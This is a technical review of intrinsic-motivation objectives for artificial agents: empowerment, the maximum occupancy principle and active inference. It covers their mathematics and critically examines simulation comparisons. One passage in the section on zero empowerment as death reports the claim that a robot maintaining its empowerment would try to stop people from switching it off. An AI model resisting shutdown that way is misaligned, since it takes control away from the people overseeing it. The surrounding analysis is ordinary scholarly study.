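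In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) extended the method to agents that have to learn how their world works as they act. They argue that empowerment suits tasks where the aim is to keep a system "alive" for as long as possible, such as balancing a pole, because failure leaves the agent with no influence. They also had to add a little noise to their simulated worlds, because in a continuous world without noise, every action leads to a slightly different state. Empowerment is then at its maximum everywhere and can't guide the agent's choices.

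Their example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that can drive, pick up a passenger and drop the passenger off. Three-step empowerment was generally high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It also rose around a waiting passenger, and around the destination when the passenger was in the car, because the taxi could do more there. A taxi driver would need to visit both places, but the model gave no reward for visiting them.

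This agreement isn't guaranteed, since an empowerment agent would work against someone who wanted the pole to fall to the right. Klyubin and colleagues reply that an upright pole is still the better starting point, because letting it fall is easy and their cart can't raise it again.

### Zero empowerment as a definition of death

*Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (Guckelsberger and Salge, 2016) makes the fullest case that empowerment tracks survival. A living thing needs energy and materials from its surroundings, and to get them it must be able to affect those surroundings and sense the result. An agent with no empowerment has lost that ability. Guckelsberger and Salge infer that it will eventually fall apart and can't recover without outside help, so zero empowerment marks the limit of its viability.

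Guckelsberger and Salge contrast empowerment with Ashby's kind of variable, such as a robot's energy level. Someone can switch off a robot whose battery is full, so a high energy level doesn't show that the robot is still functioning. Its empowerment, however, drops to zero when it is switched off. They therefore propose zero empowerment as an alternative definition of death, meaning that the agent can't recover on its own. They distinguish this from the later, irreversible loss of all the agent's organisation, which a robot suffers only if it stays off long enough to decay. They add that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

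Empowerment can also rank living states, which the viability kernel can't do. Guckelsberger and Salge imagine an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. It is equally alive in the middle and at the edge, but the wind is more likely to blow it off at the edge, so its empowerment can be lower there even before it falls. They cite an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani in which agents that maximised empowerment stayed alive even when energy was very scarce.

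But zero empowerment and death do not always coincide. The creature whose possible states are fed, hungry and dead makes no choices, so its empowerment is zero throughout its life. A patient under a general anaesthetic cannot influence the next ten minutes, but is alive and will wake up. Conversely, the corridor creature with four units of energy is certain to die but has plenty of empowerment over three steps. Zero empowerment marks the edge of the viability kernel only if the horizon is long enough and the agent has actions whose effects it can sense.

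A fall in empowerment is also weak evidence of danger. The agent in the 2005 experiment lost up to 1.86 bits of empowerment by walking away from a pushable box, with no effect on its safety. Walking into a corner also lowers empowerment, though a corner may be the safest place to hide from a predator.

Guckelsberger and Salge note that empowerment doesn't make an agent's existence precarious. The agent's dependence on food or energy has to come from its body and its world. They also assume that something has already established the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, since empowerment can be calculated for any boundary.

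### Could animals use it?

An animal can't plausibly list millions of action sequences. Salge and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that organisms calculate empowerment, from a weak one, that evolution has made them behave roughly as if they did, and they don't propose the strong one for biology. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that empowerment may have guided the evolution of more specific drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, which then took over. On this view, a hungry animal isn't seeking empowerment, and the theory would explain only why it has its drives.

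They support this with a simulation in which empowerment guided the evolution of a sensor. An agent could move around a signal source, and the sensor reported which of up to twenty detectors received the strongest signal. For agents within eleven cells of the source, the best detectors formed a cluster that roughly indicated the agent's position. For agents twelve or more cells away, they formed an arc that indicated only the direction of the source. Selection by survival would give slower feedback on changes to the sensor, because the feedback would come only after agents had lived or died. But the simulation selected for empowerment directly, so it doesn't show that selection for survival would lead to the same sensors.

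### Reacting along the way

Most of this research uses open-loop empowerment, in which the agent fixes all *n* actions in advance. Salge and colleagues expected that letting the agent react to what it senses would make little difference in most cases, but it can determine whether the agent has any control over its survival. Suppose a creature must leave a room by one of two gates, only one of which leads to safety, and it learns which one just before it has to choose. If it must commit to a gate in advance, it has a 50% chance of survival whichever gate it picks, so its open-loop empowerment over whether it survives is zero. If it can react, it can always choose whether it survives, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

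*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses such a closed-loop version to score a person's influence while a robot acts alongside them. Each of the person's actions may depend on everything that has happened so far. The score also covers the whole path of states instead of only the last one, an extension that *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* credits to Tiomkin and colleagues (2024). *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* describes a general family of such measures, which differ in how many actions and observations they include and in the delay between them. If the agent acts only at the first step, the measure corresponds to a version of causal entropic forcing, an earlier theory that models intelligent behaviour as entropy maximisation.

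Counting whole paths removes the difficulty with very long horizons. Suppose a creature has five distinguishable options at each step until it dies. Its empowerment over the whole path is 23.2 bits if it has ten steps left and 46.4 bits if it has twenty, even when the horizon extends far beyond its death. The creature therefore has a reason to postpone a death it can't avoid. In a world without chance, its empowerment over the whole path is the greatest entropy that its future path can have.

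## Maximum occupancy and its aversion to death

An agent can also maximize the entropy of its future path as a goal in itself, whether or not its actions control what happens. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this the maximum occupancy principle. Babies babble and wave their limbs, and animals explore when there is nothing obvious to gain. Theories based on reward usually explain this as learning that will bring more reward later. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues instead propose that an animal's goal is to keep acting in varied ways, and that it looks for food and safety because it can't do that once it has starved or been eaten.

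### Rewarding unlikely steps

The agent follows a path of states *s* and actions *a*, and its return is

$$R(\text{path}) = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\alpha\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\beta\ln p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The first term is the surprise of each action under the agent's own policy, and the second is the surprise of the state that follows. The weight α must be positive, while β may be zero. An agent that picks one of four actions at random earns α ln 4, or 1.39α, and one that always picks the same action earns nothing from the first term. If the action leads to either of two places with equal probability, the agent earns another 0.69β.

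The agent can't do well by taking a rare action every time, because the action would then no longer be rare. It maximises the average return from its present state, which is the value of that state:

$$V_\pi(s)=\alpha H(A\mid s)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big].$$

Here *H*(*A* | *s*) is the entropy of the agent's choice in state *s*, and *H*(*S*′ | *s*, *a*) is the entropy of the next state after action *a*. The last term is the discounted value of the next state.

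Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the logarithm from three requirements: an unlikely step must count for more than a likely one, the measure must change smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a two-step path must be the sum of the occupancies of its steps. They prove that only −ln *p*, or a positive multiple of it, meets all three. Two 50:50 choices in a row illustrate the third requirement, since they produce a path with probability 0.25, and −ln 0.25 is twice −ln 0.5. The simpler measure 1 − *p* fails this requirement because it gives the path 0.75, while the two steps add up to 1.

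The same requirement implies that a dead step, which is certain to happen, has zero occupancy. Let *C*(1) be the occupancy of a certain step. Two certain steps in a row form a path that is also certain, so *C*(1) = *C*(1) + *C*(1), and *C*(1) must be zero.

The theorem treats an action and the state that follows as a single event, which gives them equal weights. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then allow any combination of weights, and most of their simulations set β to zero, so only the variety of actions counts. Setting β to zero makes no difference in a deterministic world, because the next state has no entropy once the action is known.

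### A choice between death and a room

The best policy gives each available action the probability

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\exp\left(\frac{\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')}{\alpha}\right),\qquad V^*(s)=\alpha\ln Z(s),$$

where *Z*(*s*) is the sum of the exponentials over all the available actions. The values appear on both sides, so a computer starts with a guess for each state and recalculates until the values stop changing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this procedure always reaches the same solution, whatever the initial guess.

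*Seeking entropy*, a set of slides from their laboratory, gives a one-step example with equal weights. One action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the other leads to a third. The agent takes the first action two-thirds of the time, so each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third. If death lies further along the second branch, the agent takes the second action much less often.

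A dead agent has only one action, which keeps it in the same state. Its actions and states have zero entropy at every later step, so death has a value of zero under any policy.

Consider an agent with one action that leads to death and another that leads to a room where it will always have four actions. In the room, with α set to 1, the agent earns ln 4 per step, so the room is worth ln 4/(1 − γ). The odds in favour of the room are

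$$e^{\gamma V} = 4^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)} \text{ to } 1.$$

If γ is 0.9, the room is worth 13.9 and the odds against choosing death are 4⁹ to 1, so the agent chooses it about once in 262,000 choices. If γ is 0.5, the odds are only 4 to 1, and it chooses death one time in five. Changing α has no effect here because it scales the room's value and the divisor in the policy by the same factor. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that the policy depends only on the ratio of β to α.

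The policy never rules out a fatal action. If the room has a fifth action that kills the agent, an agent with γ of 0.5 takes it 5.6% of the time, so it lives for 18 steps on average, although it could live forever. An agent with γ of 0.9 takes the fatal action about once in a million steps.

The agent can also value a short life with many available actions above an endless life with few. If γ is 0.9, an endless life with two actions per step has a value of 6.9, while a life of four steps with nine actions each, followed by death, has a value of 7.6. If one action leads to each life, the agent chooses the short one 64% of the time. If γ is 0.99, the short life must last at least 38 steps to have the higher value. An endless life with only one action per step and no chance events has a value of zero, the same as death. A survival-reward agent would choose the endless life over the short one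 at either γ, and would value the endless life with one action per step as highly as any other endless life.

A positive β can also make danger attractive. The creature in the fed, hungry or dead example makes no choices, so its value comes entirely from the entropy of its next state. With β set to 1 and γ to 0.9, being fed is worth 4.99 and being hungry 4.98. The hungry creature is more likely to die soon, but its next state is harder to predict, partly because it might die. If γ is 0.5, being hungry is worth more, at 1.52 against 1.09. Being fed is clearly better only if the creature is more far-sighted. With γ at 0.99, the values are 17.7 for fed and 16.1 for hungry.

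### An agent that doesn't mind dying

Many reinforcement-learning methods use relative entropy, which compares the agent's policy with a default policy π₀. The agent then loses *D*(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. This looks like a small change, but it removes the aversion to death. If the default policy gives every available action the same probability, the agent's score for each step is

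$$-D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=H(A\mid s)-\ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|,$$

where |𝒜(*s*)| is the number of actions available in state *s*.

In the room with four actions, a random choice scores 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. A dead agent also scores zero, since it gets 0 − 0. No state can score more than zero, so the agent does best by choosing at random everywhere, and every state has the same value. At the fork between death and the room, it chooses death half the time, however far ahead it looks. In a supplementary simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, this agent died very quickly.

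Absolute entropy gives an agent credit for having many actions to choose from, so a living agent with four actions can score 1.39 nats more than a dead agent with one. Relative entropy removes this credit by comparing the variety of an agent's actions with the maximum possible in its current state. A dead agent always achieves that maximum because it has only one action.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also consider a default policy that gives equal probability to the same nine actions in every state, including death. A dead agent scores −ln 9, or about −2.20, at every step, and a living one can score up to zero. Each step's score is 2.20 lower than under maximum occupancy, so the agent makes the same choices and still avoids death. They find this version hard to justify because the default policy includes actions that the agent can't take.

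The modeller's list of actions therefore determines how bad death is. If the dead state had four actions that did nothing, it would be worth as much as the room. If the modeller instead gave the room ten identical copies of each action, the odds against choosing death would rise from 4⁹ to 40⁹, although the copies would not increase the agent's empowerment.

### Four rooms with food

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first compared their agent with a survival-reward agent in four connected rooms, each five cells by five. Each room had food in the corner farthest from its doors. An agent could stay still or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells not blocked by a wall. It used one unit of energy per step, could store at most 100, and died when it ran out. The 104 locations and 101 energy levels gave 10,504 states, few enough to calculate the best policy without approximating it with a neural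 network. The discount factor was 0.99.

The main text describes the rival agent as maximising food. According to the supplement, it received the survival reward plus a food bonus about 100,000 times smaller, which broke ties between equally safe actions. It also took a random action 45% of the time, a rate Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose so that both agents would survive equally well.

In runs of 50,000 steps, the maximum-occupancy agent stored energy and travelled through all four rooms. It visited every location unless each visit to food provided very little energy. The survival-reward agent mostly stayed near one food source and usually didn't visit the whole arena. An agent that always moved at random died before it had explored much.

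Part of this contrast comes from the rival agent's design. A survival reward alone doesn't rank equally safe states, so without the food bonus or the random moves, an agent that broke ties at random would also wander through all four rooms. The bonus breaks these ties in favour of food. The rival also plans around moving at random 45% of the time, which gives it a good reason to stay near food.

The maximum-occupancy agent has an extra reason to leave the food. In a corner it has only four actions, which give at most 1.39 nats per step, compared with 2.20 nats for the nine actions in an open cell. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that giving the agent nine actions in every living state affected its behaviour.

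### How hunger gives the agent a direction

When the agent has plenty of energy, almost any step leaves it able to reach food later. The actions have similar values, so it chooses among them almost at random. When it has little energy, most steps make starvation unavoidable, so the same objective leads it to head for the food with little or no variation.

The effect depends on how soon the agent would starve. Suppose an agent has one last chance to turn towards food. Turning gives it four actions at every step forever, while not turning gives it the same four actions for *n* more steps before it dies. The odds in favour of turning are 4 to the power γ^(*n*+1)/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, the agent fails to turn about 0.06% of the time with five steps left to live, 1.3% with ten, and 18% with twenty. If γ is 0.99, it almost never fails to turn in any of these cases.

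In another version of the four rooms, the agent's actions had no effect in one room, where it moved at random to a neighbouring cell or stayed where it was. This resembles the noisy-television problem in research on curiosity, in which an agent that seeks unpredictable events can get stuck watching static. With β set to 0.3, the agent earns an extra 0.66 nats per step in an open cell of the noisy room, and it still gets full credit for varying its actions. But it can't reliably walk to food from there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that agents with a higher β spent more time in the noisy room and agents with a higher γ spent less.

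### Escaping in both directions

In another simulation, the agent was a mouse sharing an arena with a cat. The mouse had a home that the cat couldn't enter, but the only food was outside, in a corner beyond an obstacle that both animals could walk around. The cat moved at random with a bias towards the mouse, so a step straight towards the mouse was about 55 times as likely as one straight away. The mouse died if it was caught or ran out of energy. β was zero, so the objective counted only the variety of the mouse's own actions.

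The mouse often approached the cat and then ran around the obstacle with the cat behind it, which left the food unguarded. It fled from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught to reach the food when it was close to starving. It circled the obstacle almost equally often in each direction, whereas the survival-reward mouse made up to 90% of its circuits clockwise. The survival-reward mouse took random actions often enough (6% of the time in one setting) to give both mice the same average lifetime. These figures come from 70 runs of 500 steps for each amount of food.

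If clockwise is even slightly safer, a survival-reward agent always chooses it, apart from its random moves. A maximum-occupancy agent chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, so with an advantage of 0.1 nats it would go clockwise only about 52% of the time. If one direction meant almost certain death, it would nearly always take the other.

### A swinging pole and a four-legged robot

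Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also used a version of the cart and pole from the empowerment experiments. The agent could push the cart hard or gently in either direction, or do nothing. It died if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees or the cart reached either end of the track.

The survival-reward agent kept the pole almost upright, as far as possible from the fatal angles. The maximum-occupancy agent swung it from side to side through a wide range of angles, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. In the main comparison, the survival-reward agent made no random moves. When the researchers added enough random moves to equalise the two agents' average lifetimes, its behaviour still varied much less than the maximum-occupancy agent's.

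They then made each push on the right half of the track fail with a fixed probability. An agent with β set to 0 spent less time there as failures became more common. With β set to 1, the agent spent the most time there at an intermediate failure rate. This is roughly as expected, since a push that always works or always fails is predictable. For some settings, time on that side shortened the agent's life considerably, so an agent that values unpredictable states may accept a greater risk of death to reach them.

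The last simulation used a four-legged robot, whose state space was too large for an exact solution. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained neural networks using soft actor-critic, which normally combines a reward with an entropy bonus, and set the reward to zero. The robot died if its torso dropped too low or rose too high. It learned to stay on its feet and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. Robots trained with a survival reward lived equally long on average, but travelled much shorter distances and spent long periods in one place.

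When the robot also needed food, the maximum-occupancy version walked straight to it and began to wander only after eating. It reached the food faster than the survival-reward version and by more varied routes. Each group had five trained robots, which is a small sample for comparing travel times. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues excluded one survival-reward robot because it often failed to find the food, but if anything, this exclusion helped the survival-reward group.

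They also added noise to the robot's movements in half of its arena. Each disturbance had two equally likely outcomes, so it added the same entropy whether it was large or small. Robots with a positive β preferred the noisy half when the disturbances were 1%, but those with a low β avoided it when the disturbances were 5% or 7%, which could more easily knock them over. In a later workshop paper, *Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, agents were attracted to objects they could play with or use as tools to reach more space.

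### What takes the place of a reward

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that their agents seek no extrinsic reward, which they define as one that depends on neither the agent's policy nor the probabilities of moving between states. The entropy of the agent's actions depends on its policy, so it isn't extrinsic by this definition. But the formula for relative entropy can be rearranged as

$$H(A\mid s)=\ln|\mathcal{A}(s)| - D(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}).$$

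The first term on the right depends only on how many actions are available in the state, and it is an extrinsic reward by the paper's own definition. In the four rooms, it is 2.20 in an open cell, 1.39 in a corner and zero in death. The second term is a penalty for departing from random choice.

If every living state has nine actions and β is zero, a maximum-occupancy agent is therefore the same as a survival-reward agent that receives 2.20 per living step minus this penalty. The reward makes the agent avoid death, while its behaviour varies because of the penalty. The survival-reward agents in the simulations had no such penalty, and their behaviour varied because they made random moves, which were equally likely in safe and dangerous situations. The simulations therefore compare two ways of producing varied behaviour at least as much as they compare agents with and without a reward.

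The designer also decides what counts as death. A robot that has fallen over can still move its legs in many ways, so it could still have high action entropy. It learns to stay upright because the designer has made falling an absorbing state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge the importance of this choice, writing that a reward function specifies what an agent should achieve, while absorbing states specify "what not to do". The slides in *Seeking entropy* likewise describe terminal states and internal states, such as energy, as critical for goal-directed behaviour.

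In the four rooms, a maximum-occupancy agent ate often when its energy store was small and rarely when it was large. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents that they rewarded for food, which ate less as entropy became more important relative to the reward. They conclude that goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a reward function. But the comparison also means that a designer can set how often the agent eats by adjusting the size of the store instead of the reward.

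Continuous actions create a further difficulty because their entropy can be negative. With a finite list of actions, entropy is never negative, so no living state can be worse than death. But if a joint can exert any force between −1 and 1, choosing evenly across the whole range gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while choosing evenly across a quarter of it gives ln 0.5, or −0.69 nats. An agent that always had to move this precisely to stay upright would score higher by dying, provided that death still counted as zero. Measuring the force in units ten times smaller would add 2.30 nats to every living step, and living would score higher again. The simulated robot learned to stay alive, so its entropy was presumably high enough, but the principle doesn't guarantee this for every body.

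A defender can reply, as with the free-energy principle, that biology settles many of these choices for animals. For example, a biologist can measure how long a mouse survives without food. But there is no obvious way to count the movements available to a mouse, and with a finer count the theory would predict a stronger aversion to death. If β is positive, the theory also requires a count of the states that follow death, and the objection that a decaying body gains entropy applies to that count.

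## The objectives compared in the same simulated worlds

The four-room and cat-and-mouse experiments compared maximum occupancy only with rewards and random movement. In *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023) also tested maximum occupancy against empowerment and active inference, in a grid world and on a cart with a hinged pole. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe in more detail a comparison in the same two kinds of world. The agents knew exactly how their world worked and could see its whole state.

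### Two worlds with nothing hidden

The grid world consisted of the same four rooms, with food in the corners. The empowerment agent started in the centre of a room with 30 units of energy. At each step, it calculated the five-step empowerment of every state it could enter next and moved to the one with the highest. It favoured the centre of the room, where it could reach many cells, until its energy ran low. It then went to the food, two diagonal steps away, and came back. It repeated this trip and visited few other cells.

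The active-inference agent planned 200 steps ahead. It preferred all places equally except for a tiny extra preference for food, which was enough to keep it at the food. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues removed this extra preference, the agent only tried to survive, and its movements varied because many actions were equally good.

The result in the rooms therefore depends heavily on how the agents choose between actions. An agent that always picks the best plan acts on even the smallest advantage, whereas a maximum-occupancy agent hardly responds to such a small advantage.

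On the cart, the empowerment agent considered three pushes at a time and held each for 0.2 seconds. It kept the pole close to upright, as in the earlier experiments by Klyubin and colleagues. Its behaviour varied only because it estimated empowerment from random samples, and better estimates made it more predictable. The active-inference agent preferred all living states equally and also avoided large angles. The further ahead it planned, the more it resembled the survival-reward agent, as the proof that the two are equivalent in worlds without chance would suggest. At every planning horizon, it visited a narrower range of states than the maximum-occupancy agent.

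Kiefer's objection about full observability applies to both worlds, since the ambiguity term has no effect when nothing is hidden. He also notes that β was 0 by default for the maximum-occupancy agents. For these two reasons, he bases his own comparison on conceptual arguments.

### Hiding the food

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) addresses the problem of full observability with a world in which the agent can't see where the food is. The agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, eight steps apart. It can stay still or step in one of four directions, and a step into the edge leaves it where it was. Each time step uses one unit of energy. A meal provides 15 units, the agent can store up to 30, and it dies when it has none left.

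At each step, a food source has a 20% chance of switching between full and empty. The agent always knows its position and energy, but it can tell whether a source contains food only by standing on it. Anywhere else, it receives a random, uninformative signal.

The agent has to keep track of how likely each source is to be full. If *b* is this probability and the agent is elsewhere, the probability one step later is

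$$b' = 0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b) = 0.2 + 0.6\,b.$$

One step after leaving a full source, an agent is 80% sure that the source still contains food. After four steps it is 56% sure, and by the time it reaches the other corner it is 51% sure, hardly better than a guess. All three kinds of agent updated their beliefs by this rule between visits to a source, but when the empowerment agent planned, it didn't account for what it might learn on the way.

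Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also describe a version in which the agent can use up a source by visiting it. But with the values listed in their appendix, a full source has a 20% chance of becoming empty whether or not the agent is on it. Unless the list contains a mistake, the two versions are identical, so the similar results don't show that the findings hold under different conditions.

The maximum-occupancy and active-inference agents could plan about a hundred steps ahead, because a computer can work out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow. Empowerment can't be computed this way, because the information in a whole path isn't the sum of the information in its steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves at random to one of two states and then acts differently in each. The link between the state and the agent's next action adds ln 2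 nats to the information in the path, but not to the information in either step.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote therefore had to list every sequence of actions, and they stopped at five steps. No cell is more than four steps from the nearest source, so the empowerment agent could reach food from any cell. But when it stood on one source, it couldn't take the other into account, and it settled near one source and explored only a little around it. A horizon of ten steps would have included both sources, but they judged that it would take too much computation. We can therefore learn little from this experiment about what an empowerment agent would do if it could plan as far ahead as the other agents.

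### Longer lives and smaller territories

The active-inference agent chose each action with a probability proportional to e^(−*dG*), where *G* is the action's expected free energy and *d* sets how strongly the agent favours actions with lower *G*. If one action's *G* is 1 nat lower than another's, the agent is about 1.6 times as likely to choose it when *d* is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when *d* is 10.

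With *d* = 0.5, the agent explored most of the grid and lived for 539 steps on average. With *d* = 10, it lived for 4,883 steps but spent 99.8% of its time on one food source. The entropy of its location fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, which is like going from an even spread over 15 cells to an even spread over two.

The change came well before the agent's individual moves became predictable. At a *d* of 2.5, a well-fed agent's choice of action could still have 60% of the maximum possible entropy, but the agent did not go far and visited the second source in only 5% of its lives.

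Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then looked for the active-inference agent that lived about as long as the maximum-occupancy agent. The closest match had a *d* of 0.8, and its choices were about as varied as the maximum-occupancy agent's.

| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference (*d* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent standing on food | 26% | 41% |
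| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

An agent that spread its time evenly over the grid would stand on food 8% of the time and be two or more steps away 76% of the time. Both agents stayed closer to food than that, but the maximum-occupancy agent ranged much more widely. It also made more trips than the active-inference agent did at any value of *d* tested. The researchers conclude that maximum occupancy achieves both exploration and survival, while active inference trades one for the other.

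That description fits the matched agents, but the maximum-occupancy agent also raises its risk of starving by travelling. Staying by one source is safer in this world. An agent that waits at an empty source has an 83% chance of seeing food appear within eight steps, while one that spends those steps walking to the other source finds food on arrival only about half the time. An agent that never left its source would starve only after some thirty consecutive empty steps, which would happen about once in 6,000 steps. The most decisive active-inference agent lived nearly that long. The agents in the table fall in the range where lives were shortest.

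Two effects besides hunger keep the active-inference agent near food. On a food source, it can observe whether the source is full, which reduces ambiguity by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per step. Its next energy level is also harder to predict there, because the source may fill or empty before the next step. The agent prefers all living states equally, so this uncertainty brings its predictions closer to its preferences and lowers the risk term by 0.50 nats. A maximum-occupancy agent with β set to 0 receives no reward for either effect.

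Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that the uncertainty in their world is concentrated around the food, and expect an active-inference agent to explore widely in a world with more hidden variables. Their experiment therefore answers only part of Kiefer's complaint. The ambiguity term now affects behaviour, but it draws the agent to the same two cells as its need for energy does. A signpost in the middle of the grid showing which source was full would have separated the two effects.

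### The price of death

The lifespans also depend on how bad death is for the active-inference agent. A dead agent stays dead, so it pays the cost of an unwanted state at every later step. If *P*(dead) is its preference for being dead, the total cost *G*⁺ satisfies

$$G^+ = -\ln P(\text{dead}) + \gamma\,G^+, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G^+ = \frac{-\ln P(\text{dead})}{1-\gamma}.$$

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave death a preference of one in a million and set γ to 0.99. Each dead step then adds a penalty of 13.8 nats, for a discounted total of about 1,382. But in their main experiments they set the total to 100, which implies a preference of e⁻¹, or 0.37. The agent therefore applied the one-in-a-million preference to the step on which it died and the much milder 0.37 to the steps afterwards.

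They tried three values and explain their choice by how the agents behaved. At 1,382, the agents lived far longer but used a much smaller part of the grid, and their behaviour was almost fixed whenever their energy fell below about 10 to 15 units. At 100, they avoided death but still explored. At 0, every agent with a *d* below about 2.5 rated being nearly dead higher than being full of energy.

The ambiguity term probably explains this last result. It penalizes each step spent away from food by 0.69 nats more than a step on it, and an indecisive agent spends much of its life away from food. If death carries no penalty, such a life can score worse than being dead. A decisive agent stays on a food source and avoids this extra penalty.

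The figure of 0.37 must be a relative weight rather than a probability. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote say that a total cost of 0 corresponds to a preference of 1, which makes death exactly as preferred as any other state. This works only if each living state also has a preference of 1, which would be impossible if preferences were probabilities. The agent can be in 750 living combinations of position and energy. If their preferences had to add up to 1, each living step would have a cost of at least 6.6 nats, and an endless life would have a total cost of at least 660 before any credit for unpredictable outcomes. A death with a cost of 100 would then be preferable to staying alive.

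Setting the penalty at 100 doesn't favour maximum occupancy in the comparison of how far the agents roam, because the active-inference agent would have explored less at 1,382. But it would also have lived longer at a given *d*, so a different agent would have matched the maximum-occupancy agent's lifespan. The figures for trips and time on food all come from agents with a penalty of 100, so they don't show whether maximum occupancy keeps its advantage at other penalties. The penalty barely affected the most decisive agents, because their choices depended only on how their options ranked.

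Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write that maximum occupancy has no parameter to tune. However, the number of actions and the discount factor determine how much an agent loses by dying. With five actions and a γ of 0.99, an endless life is worth at most ln 5/0.01, or 161 nats, and death is worth zero. Redundant actions also count towards this loss. For example, walking into the edge of the grid counts as a separate action from standing still, although both leave the agent where it is.

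### One objective with different constraints

Kiefer thinks the three objectives have more in common than these experiments suggest, because all of them maximise entropy under constraints. An empowerment agent seeks a wide variety of outcomes, but only those it can control. An active-inference agent keeps its beliefs and plans as spread out as it can while staying close to the observations it prefers. Kiefer argues that a maximum-occupancy agent also has a constraint, though a less obvious one, because the modeller builds it into the description of the world.

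He connects active inference with empowerment by removing the agent's preferences. The agent then minimises expected free energy by making its observations as informative as possible about hidden states. He argues that because its actions influence those states, its actions and observations also become closely linked, as they are for an empowered agent. He cites an earlier claim by Friston and others that empowerment is the special case of active inference in which every plan is equally risky.

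One step in the preprint's derivation is wrong as written. The mutual information in empowerment can be written as the entropy of the outcomes minus their remaining entropy once the actions are known, or as the entropy of the actions minus their remaining entropy once the outcome is known. Kiefer mixes the two formulas, subtracting the remaining entropy of the outcomes from the entropy of the actions. If an agent chooses evenly among nine actions that all lead to the same outcome, his expression gives 2.20 nats, but the correct answer is zero because the agent has no influence. His expression makes empowerment look more like maximum occupancy than it is, because it rewards varied actions even when they change nothing.

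Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that maximum occupancy can also approximate empowerment if β is negative. The agent then seeks varied actions with predictable results. Kiefer accepts the connection but thinks a negative β goes against the spirit of the theory, which is to occupy as many states as possible.

The hidden constraint in maximum occupancy is the division of the world into an agent with actions and the states those actions affect. The modeller leaves the agent only one action when it dies, so an agent that seeks variety has to preserve itself. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely agree. They describe maximum occupancy and active inference as combining a pressure to explore with a pressure to stay alive, and say that absorbing states play the same role in maximum occupancy as preferences do in active inference. They still see an advantage in not having to specify preferences, whereas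 Kiefer thinks the modeller has specified something equivalent.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't test a version of active inference that comes even closer to maximum occupancy. Their active-inference agent acts randomly to a degree set by *d*, but it isn't rewarded for this randomness when it plans. Kiefer says that a full treatment should reward the agent for keeping its plans varied. Suppose the agent were rewarded for the entropy of its choice at every step, in a fully observable, deterministic world where it preferred all living states equally. Its score for each living step would be the entropy of its actions plus a constant, and its score for each dead step would be a lower constant. It would then be a maximum-occupancy agent with an added survival reward.

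The two agents also differ because Mylonas and Moreno-Bote again set β to 0, a choice Kiefer had criticised in the earlier experiments. With β set to 1, a maximum-occupancy agent on a food source would gain 0.50 nats per step from uncertainty about whether the source was about to change, so it would share one of the active-inference agent's reasons for staying near food.

Kiefer takes the idea much further, suggesting that on the longest timescale all agents maximise occupancy because the universe as a whole moves towards equilibrium. He borrows Schopenhauer's phrase "will to live" for the basic drive behind all three objectives. This claim is too general to distinguish an agent that sits by its food from one that keeps crossing the grid, so any difference in their behaviour has to come from the constraints.

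### A wider range of worlds

Moreno-Bote helped develop the maximum occupancy principle and is an author of all the head-to-head comparisons above. Kiefer, who defends active inference, works for the company VERSES and thanks Friston for conversations about the work. Neither fact makes the results wrong, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report how the penalty for dying changes them. But their simulated world has only 25 cells and two things to be uncertain about. They say that other energy limits and refilling rates affected how cautious the agents were but not how the three methods compared. A different layout could have a larger effect.

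*Merits of Curiosity* (2025) is by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, who are outside the group that proposed maximum occupancy. They tested agents in many more worlds, using a program they wrote to generate environments with different numbers of states, connections between them and amounts of randomness. Each agent pursued one of six objectives, which included empowerment and maximum occupancy but not low expected free energy. They measured how quickly an agent discovered every state, how accurately it learned the rules of its world and how evenly it spread its visits.

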